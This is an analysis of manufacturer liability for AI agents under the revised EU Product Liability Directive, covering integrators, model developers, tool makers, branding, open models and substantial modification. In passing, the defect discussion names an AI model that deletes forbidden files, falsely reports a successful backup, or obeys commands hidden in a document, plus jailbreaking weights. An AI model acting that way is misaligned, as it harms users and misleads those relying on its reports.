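# Who counts as the manufacturer of an AI agent under the revised EU Product Liability Directive

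## Whom does the Directive call a manufacturer, and how does an AI agent fit?

Product liability law decides who pays when a product harms someone. Since 1985, the European Union's rules have been based on a directive, a type of EU law that each member state must write into its national law. Under the 1985 text, the producer of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, even if the producer was not careless. Its drafters had cars, medicines and kettles in mind, and lawyers argued for years over whether it covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) replaces it. The new law ("the Directive") keeps the basic rule, adds software to the definition of a product, and applies to products that companies first supply after 9 December 2026.

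Most of the Directive's rules apply to one role, the manufacturer. There is rarely any doubt about who manufactured a kettle, but several companies may have contributed to an AI agent that causes damage. An AI agent here means an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement in between.

### Liability without fault

An injured person who sues under the Directive has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was negligent. A company that tested its agent for a year and followed every industry guideline is still liable if a defect in the agent caused the damage.

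A product is defective under Article 7 when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, not what the victim hoped or the maker intended. Courts weigh all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. Under Recital 32, whoever designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Recitals are the numbered explanations before an EU law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding on their own, and much of the Directive's material on AI appears only in recitals.

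Proving a defect in an agent can be hard because the same request may lead to a different action the next day, and the company usually holds the logs. Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. In a case about an AI system, the claimant does not have to explain the system's inner workings to show this difficulty (recital 48). The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

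One defence available to manufacturers is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict it. A court may also reduce the award if the victim was partly to blame. Article 15 prohibits any contract clause, including one in terms of service, that limits or excludes liability towards the injured person.

### The layers of an agent

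An AI agent is built on a general-purpose model, usually a large language model, which a model developer trains and often runs on its own servers. Another company, the integrator, writes the program around the model and instructions for what the agent is for and what it must not do. When a user makes a request, the program sends it to the model along with the instructions. The model replies with text. If the text calls for a tool, such as a file manager or a payment interface, the program runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which produces its next step. The cycle repeats until the task ends or the program stops it.

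The tools often come from still other firms. Finally, someone deploys the agent by connecting it to real files and accounts and deciding what it may do without asking. This may be a consumer at home or a business that offers the agent to its own customers. One company can fill several of these roles, and some model developers sell finished agents themselves.

In a hypothetical case, a consumer buys a household agent from an integrator that built it on another company's hosted model and added a file tool from a third firm. The consumer asks the agent to delete duplicate files from a family computer and to pay a roofer. The agent erases the family's photographs, which a recovery service restores for €1,800, and sends the roofer's €5,000 to the wrong account.

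### Software is a product, information is not

Article 4(1) defines a product as any movable, and includes electricity, raw materials, digital manufacturing files and software. It does not mention software that stays on the supplier's servers, the form in which most people use an agent. Under Recital 13, however, software, including AI systems, is a product whether it is stored on a device, accessed through a network or the cloud, or supplied as a subscription service. A free version also counts if the company supplies it in the course of business. Only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity is excluded.

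A company might argue that its hosted agent is a service, since recital 17 excludes "services as such" from the Directive. That argument is weak because the Parliament and the Council expressly included the software-as-a-service model.

Another sentence of recital 13 leaves more room for doubt. Under it, information is not a product, and the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. There is a precedent in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had printed a column recommending that grated horseradish be left on the skin for two to five hours to treat rheumatic pain. The correct time was two to five minutes. A reader kept the poultice on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the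 advice was a service, the paper was only its medium, and the mistake was unrelated to the paper's own characteristics. The reader could still try other grounds, such as fault.

Suppose the household agent gives its owner the same advice about horseradish. The integrator would argue that *Krone* applies, because the advice is information whether it appears in print or on a screen. The owner would reply that the newspaper only printed what a columnist had written, whereas the agent's software generates the advice itself, so a tendency to give dangerous advice is a characteristic of the product. Both positions are defensible, and the Directive does not settle which is right. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a case note in the *European Review of Private Law*, agrees with the outcome of *Krone* but not with all of the court's reasoning.

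The claimant has a much stronger case when the agent acts, for example by deleting data, because no person first reads its output and decides whether to follow it. The software does the damage "through its execution", in the words of recital 13. Recital 16 makes a similar distinction, since digital files as such are not products but a design file that drives a 3D printer is. Information can therefore fall within the Directive when it makes a machine do something, but not when it is meant for a human reader. Some cases involve both, such as when an agent shows its user a misleading summary of what it is about to do and the user clicks "approve". The better view is probably that the execution decides, because there would have been no damage without it, though a court might count the careless click against the user.

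### Which losses count

Only natural persons, or those who take over their claims, such as an insurer that has already paid, can claim compensation under the Directive. Article 6 gives a closed list of the damage covered. The list includes death and personal injury, including psychological harm. Under recital 21, a medical professional must have recognised and certified the psychological harm, and it must affect the victim's general state of health. The list also includes damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

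The Directive covers property used for both work and private life, such as a laptop used for office work and family films, but it doesn't cover data used for both. Recital 22 excludes data in professional use "even if not exclusively so". The difference matters for agents because they tend to work on both property and data. If an agent wiped a freelance photographer's mixed-use archive, the photographer could claim for a ruined hard drive but not for the pictures.

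The list leaves out pure economic loss, meaning money that someone loses without any injury, property damage or destroyed data. Under Recital 24, neither pure economic loss nor privacy infringement nor discrimination triggers liability by itself. The exclusion of pure economic loss is a serious gap for software that buys, books and pays on a person's behalf, because a misdirected payment is about the most ordinary harm such software can do.

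Banks already worry about losses of that kind. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that JPMorgan Chase announced in October 2026 that it was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. A spokesperson told Fortune that the bank denies access when it detects an agent trying to get in by obtaining a customer's banking credentials. In November, major American banks were warning customers that they might have to pay for their agents' errors, according to Michelle (2026) in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*. The Directive does not apply to a dispute between an American bank and its American customer, but it would not help a consumer in Europe whose agent empties an account either. That consumer would have to rely on contract, payment law or a national claim based on fault, all of which Article 2(4) leaves open.

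In the invented case, the consumer can claim the €1,800 for the photographs but not the €5,000. If a free backup had existed, there would have been no material loss to claim (recital 20). Whether the consumer can claim compensation for distress over the photographs depends on national law.

The word "pure" matters here because Article 6(2) covers all material losses that result from damage on the list. If the agent had erased the only copy of the key to the consumer's digital wallet, the loss of the money would result from the destruction of private data, and the consumer could arguably recover it under the Directive's wording.

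### Developing, commissioning and branding

Under Article 4(10), a person can be a manufacturer in several ways, and more than one person can qualify for the same product. Point (a) covers anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces" it. The integrator of the household agent plainly develops a product, because it chose the model, wrote the instructions and the program, and connected the tools. It is still the manufacturer even though it did not train the model, just as a car maker that buys its brakes from a supplier is still the maker of the car. The model developer and the maker of the file tool have developed their own products, and whether they are liable for the agent's failure depends on the separate rules for components. Point (c), which covers products that someone makes for their own use, matters mostly to businesses that build agents in-house.

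Point (b) first covers anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured". A furniture chain that orders a household agent from a software studio, to its own specification, fits those words even if it writes none of the code. Read literally, point (b) covers the chain whether or not it puts its name on the agent, because an "or" separates commissioning from branding. EU product-safety law requires both. Under Decision No 768/2008/EC, the general template for such laws, a person who has a product made is its manufacturer only if they also market it under their own name, and under recital 12 the Directive's definitions should follow that template. A court could use this to narrow point (b), although the plain wording and the aim of protecting victims both weigh against doing so. The Directive also sets no threshold for how much say a customer must have before it "has" an agent designed, though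 ticking options in a vendor's menu is surely too little.

The rest of point (b) covers people who present themselves as the manufacturer by putting their name, trademark or other distinguishing feature on the product. There is a lot of case law on this, and it is strict. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Keskinäinen Vakuutusyhtiö Fennia v Koninklijke Philips NV* (2022), a Finnish insurer had paid out after a coffee machine set fire to a home. A Philips subsidiary had made the machine in Romania. It carried the Philips and Saeco logos, which were trademarks of the parent company, as well as an Italian address and the words "Made in Romania". Philips argued that it was not the producer. The Finnish Supreme Court asked whether a trademark owner must also present itself as the producer in some other way.

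The Court answered no. Putting one's mark on the product, or allowing someone else to put it there, is enough. A company that does so uses its reputation to make the product more attractive, which justifies holding it liable. The Finnish court had thought it relevant to ask who was best placed to prevent the damage. The Court of Justice refused to look for a single most appropriate defendant, because several people can be producers at once and the consumer may claim the full amount from any of them. The division of responsibility between Philips and its subsidiary did not affect the consumer.

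Two years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *Ford Italia SpA v ZP and Stracciari SpA* (2024). A German company, Ford WAG, had built a car whose airbag failed in an accident in December 2001. Ford Italia had only distributed the car, had put no mark on it, and had named Ford WAG as the producer on the invoice. The Court nevertheless held that a supplier presents itself as the producer if its name, or a distinctive part of it, matches both the manufacturer's name and the mark on the product, even if someone else put the mark there. Ford Italia could still seek reimbursement from the manufacturer under national law.

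Both rulings interpret the 1985 directive, but they will almost certainly apply to the revised one too. It keeps the branding clause in nearly the same words, and its recital 36 repeats the Court's reasoning from *Fennia* that people who put their name on a product appear to be involved in making it or to take responsibility for it. Commentators agree, including in the law-firm article *The Product Supplier as a “Producer” under the EU Product Liability Directive* and the blog post *Suppliers sharing names with producers beware* (2025).

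For a white-label agent, the answer is therefore fairly clear. If a telephone company sells the household agent under its own name, it is a manufacturer by branding, and the integrator that built the agent is a manufacturer by development. The consumer can claim the whole €1,800 from either. Naming the real builder in the terms will not protect the telephone company from liability, since naming it on the invoice did not protect Ford Italia. Hosted software has no casing to put a badge on, but an app icon, a start screen or the name under which the agent introduces itself would seem to serve the same purpose. Under *Ford Italia*, a national sales subsidiary also counts as a manufacturer if it shares its parent's name, as many do, and supplies the parent's agent under that name.

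The case is harder when an agent bears the integrator's brand and, in smaller type below it, a "powered by" label with the model developer's name, used with permission. A claimant would rely on the wording of *Fennia*, arguing that the developer has authorised the use of its trademark on the product, benefits from the display, and appears from the label to have been involved in production. The developer would answer that the name has to present it as the manufacturer of that product, while "powered by" presents it as the source of one part, much as a sticker on a laptop names the maker of the processor.

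A developer that counted as manufacturer of the whole agent would be liable for a faulty file tool it had never seen. Neither judgment dealt with an ingredient brand, but the developer has the stronger argument against being treated as that manufacturer as long as its label is modest and another company's name is clearly more prominent. If the developer's mark dominated the screen, the case would be much more like that of the coffee machine. If the integrator uses the developer's name without permission, the developer has not presented itself as the manufacturer.

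### When the manufacturer is outside the EU

Many model developers and integrators are based in the United States or China. They are liable under the Directive like anyone else, but a judgment against them may be difficult to enforce. Article 8(1)(c) therefore lets the injured person also claim against a party in the EU. The importer is liable alongside the foreign manufacturer, and so is the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person in the EU with a written mandate to act for it on specified tasks. If there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU, the fulfilment service provider is liable.

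These roles come from trade in physical goods. An importer is whoever places a product from a third country on the EU market. When a consumer in Lyon opens an account on the website of a Californian integrator, there is no intermediary, and the integrator places its own product on the market. A European reseller, or a subsidiary that signs the contracts with European customers, might qualify as importer if it is the first to supply the agent in the EU. A fulfilment service provider must offer at least two of four services: warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. Comparing a data centre to a warehouse is strained, and a court would have to extend the comparison to a second service as well. The authorised representative fits software better, since the role needs only a mandate, but a foreign company may not have one if no law obliges it to appoint one.

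If the injured person cannot identify any liable company in the EU, they may ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself (Article 8(3)). The same rule applies to an online platform, which could include an app store, if it leads the average consumer to believe that the product comes from the platform or from a trader under its control. A direct sale from a foreign website involves no distributor or platform, so the consumer can claim only against the manufacturer abroad.

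### The start date and late member states

The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. Taken literally, Articles 2 and 21 leave a product that first appears on 9 December itself under neither directive. Recital 63 excludes only products from before that day, which suggests that the new rules should apply to it.

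For hosted agents, the more practical difficulty is determining when the supply happened. A product is placed on the market when a company first makes it available in the EU. Product-safety law applies this to each individual item, so a kettle sold in January 2027 is a new product even if the model dates from 2020. A hosted agent has no individual items. If the integrator launched it in September 2026 and the consumer subscribed the following February, the integrator would argue that the old law applies, and the consumer would argue that each new subscription is a separate supply. The Directive does not settle the point, though a large enough later change to the agent can bring it under the new rules.

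Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line. If a state misses that date, the consumer would have to sue under the existing national statute, because under settled case law of the Court of Justice a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. Judges must read that statute in the light of the Directive as far as its wording allows, and they may well be able to treat software as a product. They would find it much harder to award the €1,800, because the destruction of data is a kind of damage with no counterpart in the 1985 text. The consumer could in principle claim compensation from the state for failing to implement the Directive in time, but this would take a lot of litigation relative to the loss of a set of family photographs, since the consumer must show a sufficiently serious breach and a direct link between the delay and the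 loss.

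## Who answers when the fault lies in the underlying model or a connected tool?

The integrator of the household agent did not train the model or write the file tool, but it is liable to the family if either fails. Article 8(1)(a) of the directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, and the closing sentence of Article 8(1) extends that liability to damage from a defective component that became part of the product within that manufacturer's control. Under point (b), the component's own manufacturer is also liable if the component was defective, was integrated or connected "within the manufacturer's control", and made the agent as a whole defective.

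A model that occasionally picks the wrong file may not make an agent defective if everything the agent deletes stays in a recycle bin for a month.

A family that knows only that its photographs are gone can sue the integrator and leave the companies to work out which part failed. Being able to sue the model or tool provider as well helps the family mainly when the integrator is insolvent or out of reach. The integrator will always want to recover from that provider what it paid the family.

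### Is a model a component?

Recital 13 of the Directive treats software developers, "including AI system providers", as manufacturers. It does not mention model suppliers, and the EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems. For this reason, Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, considers the Directive's wording inconclusive and recommends a functional approach. Model developers can be component manufacturers if their models are essential parts of the systems that others build on them.

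The definition in Article 4(4) supports that approach. A component is any item, tangible or intangible, or any related service that is part of a product or connected with it. Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are an intangible item if the integrator downloads them and runs them itself. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one or more of its functions. A hosted model fits that definition because an agent cannot perform any of its functions without its model. *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) points out that software is now a product, so a service connected only to software is covered too.

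Developers could counter that the weights are mere information or, relying on *Krone*, the horseradish case, that a model only produces text. Wagner (2026) maintains in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, a statement to the German parliament, that wrong medical advice from a chatbot remains outside product liability. But the journalist Bertuzzi (2024) notes in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* that *Krone* concerned a product, not a component. Also, in an agent, a program reads the model's text and carries it out.

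The law firm Freshfields and Chambers' practitioner guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) both treat a component's maker as liable alongside the maker of the final product, and Freshfields applies this to AI components. A court will very probably take the same view of companies that make the underlying models.

### When is a general-purpose model defective?

It is much harder to say when a model is itself defective. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell doubts that the Directive's criteria of foreseeable use and public expectations suit a model that can do almost anything. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only within a particular agent, with its own tools and environment. Bertuzzi adds that the AI Act sets stricter safety rules for applications than for models. A claimant can therefore more easily find a breach that leads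 a court to presume that the application is defective.

In American law, the component parts doctrine covers this problem. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) summarises it as making a supplier liable only if the component is itself defective, the integration makes it defective, or the supplier participates substantially in the integration. The paper also describes a general aversion to holding the creators of general-purpose systems liable for harm further down the chain. The Directive has no special protection for general-purpose components, so a company that makes brittle screws is liable for them whatever they were meant to hold together.

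Like a brittle screw, a model would be a defective component if it had a flaw that made it unsafe in most agents. It might order deletions that its instructions forbid, report that a backup succeeded when the tool had returned an error, or obey commands that a stranger has hidden in a document it was asked to summarise. The last of these would be a security weakness, which can make a product defective under recital 32. The developer's marketing also matters, because a developer that advertises its model for agents that manage files would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

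No model follows its instructions every time, and the Directive sets no acceptable error rate. A rival's lower error rate does not by itself prove a defect (Article 7(3)), but a notice that "the model can make mistakes" does not make an otherwise defective model safe (recital 31). Under recital 30, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Since every copy of a model version is identical, a judgment about one agent could help claimants against others that use the same version in a similar way.

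### What the integrator controls

The integrator is liable for a faulty component only if the component became part of the agent within the integrator's control. Under Article 4(5), this means that the integrator added or connected the component, or authorised or consented to someone else doing so. Presenting another company's component as part of the product also counts (recital 18). An integrator does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component.

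Article 4(5) also treats a manufacturer as having control if it can supply software updates. Nearly every integrator can update its agent, so read literally, the provision would give it control over every tool a user adds, and the limits in recital 18 would have no effect for software. The provision makes more sense as a rule about how long a manufacturer remains responsible for its own product. *Stellungnahme Wendehorst*, another statement to the German parliament, counts the definition of control among the Directive's weak points.

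The integrator chose and connected the model and the bundled file tool, so both are plainly within its control, even if the developer changes the hosted model after the agent's launch. Under Article 11(2), the integrator cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose later if the cause is software or a related service within its control. Internet access is not a related service, but an agent that loses files whenever the connection drops may itself be defective (recital 17).

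Tools that users add are harder to classify. Many agents accept any tool that follows a published connection standard. Publishing the standard only makes connections possible, and recommending tools in a list probably doesn't amount to authorising them either. An in-app store in which the integrator reviews each tool and installs it on request looks much more like authorisation. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television that the manufacturer presents as including a video application, which the buyer has to download from another company's website. The television manufacturer is liable for defects in the application. An integrator that advertises photo sorting as a feature but sends customers elsewhere for the sorting tool is in much the same position.

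Some agents also contact other companies' agents. The household agent might ask a roofer's scheduling agent for an appointment, although the integrator has never heard of the roofer. A claimant could argue that the integrator makes this connection, because its software does so without seeking anyone's approval. The integrator would answer that it only made contact possible, and that a browser maker is not responsible for every website. The Directive does not address this situation. The integrator has the better argument for chance encounters, because it can hardly consent to a connection it knows nothing about. A partner agent that the integrator selected in advance is more like a bundled tool.

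The integrator is liable for defects in its own agent even when it does not control the tool or other agent involved. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products on the integrator's agent when deciding whether it is defective (Article 7(2)(d)). An agent that deletes files on instructions from a stranger's agent is probably unsafe in itself, and the stranger's contribution does not reduce the integrator's liability (Article 13(1)).

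### Whose control does point (b) mean?

The words "the manufacturer's control" in Article 8(1)(b) could refer to the manufacturer of the component or of the finished product, since the sentence mentions both. Wagner (2024) takes them to mean the component's manufacturer, so a service provider is not liable if someone connects a product to its service without the provider's consent: "No control, no liability." This fits the principle he finds throughout the Directive, that liability should follow control over the risk. He bases the liability of the finished product's manufacturer on that manufacturer's knowledge and consent instead.

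The Directive's text suggests that a component maker can be liable without having consented to the integration. Article 4(5) defines control by what "the manufacturer of a product" does or permits with regard to components, and recital 36 likewise refers to control by the finished product's manufacturer. The German government's bill to implement the Directive, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), follows this reading. Section 4(1) makes both the component maker and the product's manufacturer liable if the latter integrated the component or agreed to its integration, and it does not require the component maker's consent. Wagner told parliament that the bill as a whole fully carried out the Directive's mandate. The Bundestag passed the law in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*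 (2026), but only the Court of Justice can settle what the Directive means.

Suppose the integrator connects its agent to a cloud-storage company's software through an interface that the company never opened to outsiders, and a bug in that software causes the agent to delete the wrong files. The storage company is not liable under point (b) on Wagner's reading, but it is on the other reading, because the integrator controlled the connection. Holding a company liable for a connection it never allowed seems harsh, and this is the best argument for Wagner's view. Even on the other reading, though, the company could argue that nobody could foresee this use of its software, or that the integrator's design was to blame. Wagner's reading may not protect the company completely either, since its software is itself a product and the family could try a claim under point (a).

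In the opposite case, a user connects a tool whose maker allows any agent to use it, but the integrator has not consented. On Wagner's reading, the tool maker is liable under point (b). On the other reading, point (b) does not apply, but recital 36 allows a claim against the tool maker if the tool is itself a product, as software is. The result differs only for components that are not products, such as a feed of pure data. The dispute makes no difference for most models, because a developer that sells access for building agents has consented, and so has the integrator.

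### Who owes the €1,800?

Suppose the file tool correctly identifies which photographs have no other copy, and the integrator's instructions forbid deleting them, but the model issues a command to delete them anyway. The consumer can claim the full €1,800 from the integrator. The model developer is liable for the same amount if the model is itself defective. The consumer would have to prove that defect, with the help of the Directive's presumptions, so the integrator is easier to claim against. The maker of the file tool is not liable, because its tool worked.

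If the bundled tool compares only file names and sizes, it may report different photographs as duplicates. The model then works properly, but on false information. The consumer can sue the integrator and the tool maker for the €1,800, but not the model developer.

The consumer might instead have installed a tool from a fourth firm in place of the bundled one, without the integrator having offered or approved it. If this tool has the same flaw, its maker is liable. The integrator is not liable for that flaw, but it may be liable for a defect in its own agent, for example if the agent lets a newly installed tool erase thousands of files without asking. In that case the consumer can claim from both.

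Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker that the consumer sues under point (b) is not liable if it proves that the agent's defect is attributable to the agent's design or to instructions the integrator gave the component maker. The bundled tool's maker could rely on this defence if the integrator had ordered a quick comparison by name and size to save time. The model developer could argue that the integrator's program carried out every deletion without checking it. The integrator's standing instructions are addressed to the model rather than its developer, but they are part of the agent's design, so the defence should cover them too.

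The Directive does not settle what happens when a weak model and a careless design both contribute to the defect. The developer may also struggle to prove its case, because the integrator usually holds the logs. If the consumer sues only the developer, the Directive gives the developer no right to obtain the logs, since recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to other rules.

### Dividing the bill

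Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable under Article 12, so the consumer can sue any of them for the whole €1,800 but can collect it only once. The company that pays may then seek recourse from the others under national law. Under section 15 of the German bill, each company's share depends on the circumstances, particularly how far it caused the damage. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) suggests factors that could also help determine the shares, such as the companies' relative expertise and whether a supplier should have foreseen the use.

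If a court put two thirds of the responsibility on the tool maker, an integrator that had paid the family would be entitled to €1,200 from it. If the tool maker were bankrupt, the integrator would bear the loss.

The integrator may also have waived its right of recourse by contract. Article 12(2) expressly allows this if the supplier of the faulty software was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. In EU law, that means fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a start-up owned by a large company will usually not qualify.

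Large model developers might want the same protection. Bertuzzi expects they could use their licences to ask integrators to waive recourse, which would leave small businesses paying for defects in a large company's model. Such a waiver may be valid in some member states and not in others. Article 12(2) could be read as allowing only small suppliers to benefit from one, but the Directive otherwise leaves recourse to national law, and its ban on exclusion clauses in Article 15 protects only the injured person. Even where the waiver is valid, the family can still sue the developer.

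### Open models

The integrator may have built its agent on a model that anyone can download for free. Article 2(2) exempts non-commercial open-source software, which recital 14 describes as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. Uploading such software to a public repository does not count as supplying it on the market, unless it is done in the course of a commercial activity.

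A company that releases its model's weights may not qualify for the open-source exemption, for two reasons. First, the release may not count as open source. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, and many companies keep the training data and training code to themselves. Some licences also prohibit certain uses or exclude large competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the freedoms in recital 14. Second, even a release under a fully open licence may be commercial. It is commercial if the company charges a price or collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability, as the law firm SKW Schwarz explains. A company that does neither may still release a model to attract customers to its paid services. Recital 26 treats products given away in a sponsoring campaign as commercial, and a court could well apply the same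 reasoning to such a release.

Wagner sees the exemption as a privilege for private developers who contribute in their spare time, rather than for a type of software. On that view, a university researcher's model would normally be exempt, while a technology company's free model normally would not. The Directive does not mention model weights, so the question remains open until a court decides it.

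If the exemption applies, the integrator is liable for defects in the model because it placed the agent on the market by supplying it commercially. The model's developer is not liable, since it never placed anything on the market (recital 15). The integrator also has no recourse against the developer under Article 14, which allows recourse only against companies that are themselves liable under the Directive. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes a similar shift under the AI Act, where some burdens pass to whoever deploys a freely released model. If the integrator fine-tunes the model, the rules on modified products may apply as well.

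This arrangement protects the family only if the integrator is responsible for adding the free software. If the consumer installs a hobbyist's free file tool without the integrator's consent, the hobbyist is exempt and the tool is outside the integrator's control. Unless the agent itself was unsafe, nobody owes the family the €1,800 under the Directive.

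## When does changing an agent make someone else its manufacturer?

Suppose a reseller takes the household agent, trains its model further so that it reminds elderly people to take their medicines, and sells the result. Although the reseller built neither the agent nor the model, it still counts as a manufacturer under Article 8(2) of the Directive if it substantially modified the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied it or put it into service.

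The legislators had refurbished goods in mind. Under recital 39, a company that substantially modifies a product should be liable as its manufacturer, but a company that only repairs one should not. Consumers who rewrite their own agent's instructions do not become manufacturers this way, because supplying a product or putting it into service has to be part of a commercial activity. A care home that adapts the agent for its own residents probably does become a manufacturer, even if it never sells the agent, because its first commercial use of the modified agent puts a new product into service.

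### Two routes to a substantial modification

Under Article 4(18), a change is substantial if EU or national product-safety rules treat it as substantial. The Directive's own test applies only where those rules set no threshold. Under that test, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the level of risk.

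Recital 39 states the fallback test more loosely. A modification is substantial if it changes the product's intended functions, affects its compliance with safety requirements or alters its risk profile. Under that wording, a reseller that taught the household agent to write birthday poems would have substantially modified it, even though the change endangers nobody. The article should prevail, because a recital cannot override it.

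If an integrator foresees in its risk assessment that resellers will adapt the agent for medicine reminders, the adaptation is not substantial under the fallback test, and the reseller is not a manufacturer under Article 8(2). If the assessment does not mention reminders, the reseller may well be one. An integrator can therefore shift liability towards its resellers by foreseeing fewer adaptations in its assessment, though a careless assessment may count against it in other ways. The Directive does not say how specific the assessment has to be. A line such as "resellers may fine-tune the model" is probably too vague, since it identifies no new purpose whose risks could have been assessed.

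### Which safety law sets the threshold?

The EU's AI Act defines substantial modification in Article 3(23), but the definition fits only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Before sale, such a system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. A later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that retraining can therefore fall outside the definition if the provider planned it. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) makes the same point about systems that continue to learn, and says the duties for credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, many high-risk systems may have no assessment for a court to compare a change against.

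An ordinary household agent is not high-risk, so a court would have to look elsewhere for a definition of substantial change. Recital 39 of the Directive names the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products. Under Article 13(3) of that regulation, a change is substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it, it alters the hazard or raises the risk, and someone other than the end user made it. It is uncertain whether the regulation covers standalone software. The Commission's guidance includes software and apps, but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents under EU Law*, think standalone software probably falls outside, because the legislators left it out of the regulation's definition of a product but expressly included it in the Directive.

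Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025) that the AI Act is the more specific law and that its definition of substantial modification should take precedence, which would give both laws the same concept. But Article 3(23) measures a change against a conformity assessment that the household agent never undergoes, so the AI Act seems to set no threshold for it. The choice between the General Product Safety Regulation and the fallback test will seldom affect the result, since both require an unforeseen change and a new or greater hazard.

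The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, could make more of a difference. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) reports that a change is substantial under that law if it affects compliance with cybersecurity requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. A new purpose would then be enough, even without a new hazard. Nannini and colleagues note that the law concerns cybersecurity rather than safety in general, and that it may not cover agents supplied only over the web. A claimant could reply that Article 7(2)(f) of the Directive counts safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements as product-safety requirements. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, was preparing guidelines in June 2026 on substantial modification under the AI Act.

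### How much change to a model is too much?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model under the AI Act if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission expects a change of that size to significantly alter the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

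Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of a model's parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so to use a third of the developer's compute, the reseller would need about a third as much data. If the developer trained the model on ten trillion words and the reseller fine-tunes it on 20,000 sample conversations of 500 words each, the reseller uses ten million words, a millionth of the original amount.

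Such a small change can still be dangerous. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task made it misbehave much more broadly. New instructions, new filters and retrieval (looking up documents and passing them to the model with the user's request) use no training compute. A compute threshold also encourages companies to work around it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that companies may steer a model with prompts rather than fine-tune it, so that they can deny making a substantial change even when the effect is the same.

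Hacker and Holweg considered treating all fine-tuning as substantial unless tests showed otherwise, but thought this would burden small companies too heavily. They would keep the one-third compute threshold and combine it with "consequence scanning", a structured check of whom the change might harm and how. The method comes from engineering, where failure analysis ranks possible faults by how severe they are, how likely they are and how easy they are to notice. A company that exceeds the threshold, or whose scan reveals a major new risk, would normally become the provider. They apply this test to changes ranging from prompts to distillation.

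| Change | What the company does | Hacker and Holweg's view |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Writes standing instructions for the model | Not substantial, unless the instructions create a major risk |
| Settings | Adjusts, for example, how random the answers are | Usually not substantial |
| Retrieval | Gives the model documents to consult | Usually not substantial, but sensitive sources such as nuclear safety data may change that |
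| Custom assistant | Combines instructions, documents and sometimes memory | Not substantial, unless the combination creates a major risk |
| Light fine-tuning | Trains the model briefly on a small dataset | Usually not substantial, unless the scan finds new risks |
| Deeper fine-tuning | Trains on large or risky datasets, or on human or AI feedback | Substantial |
| Jailbreaking the weights | Alters the model to remove its safeguards | Substantial |
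| Distillation | Trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one | A new model |

The scan makes this a better test than compute alone, but it applies to models, while Article 8(2) applies to products. In one of Hacker and Holweg's cases, a company gives a model outdated maintenance manuals to consult, and the resulting advice leads to a worker's injury. Hacker and Holweg conclude that the company does not become a model provider, because the fault lies in the system around the model, and they leave the injury to national tort law. Under the Directive, that system is part of the product. If someone had added the manuals to a finished maintenance assistant, a court would have to consider whether this gave the assistant an unforeseen new purpose and a new hazard, even though nobody changed the model.

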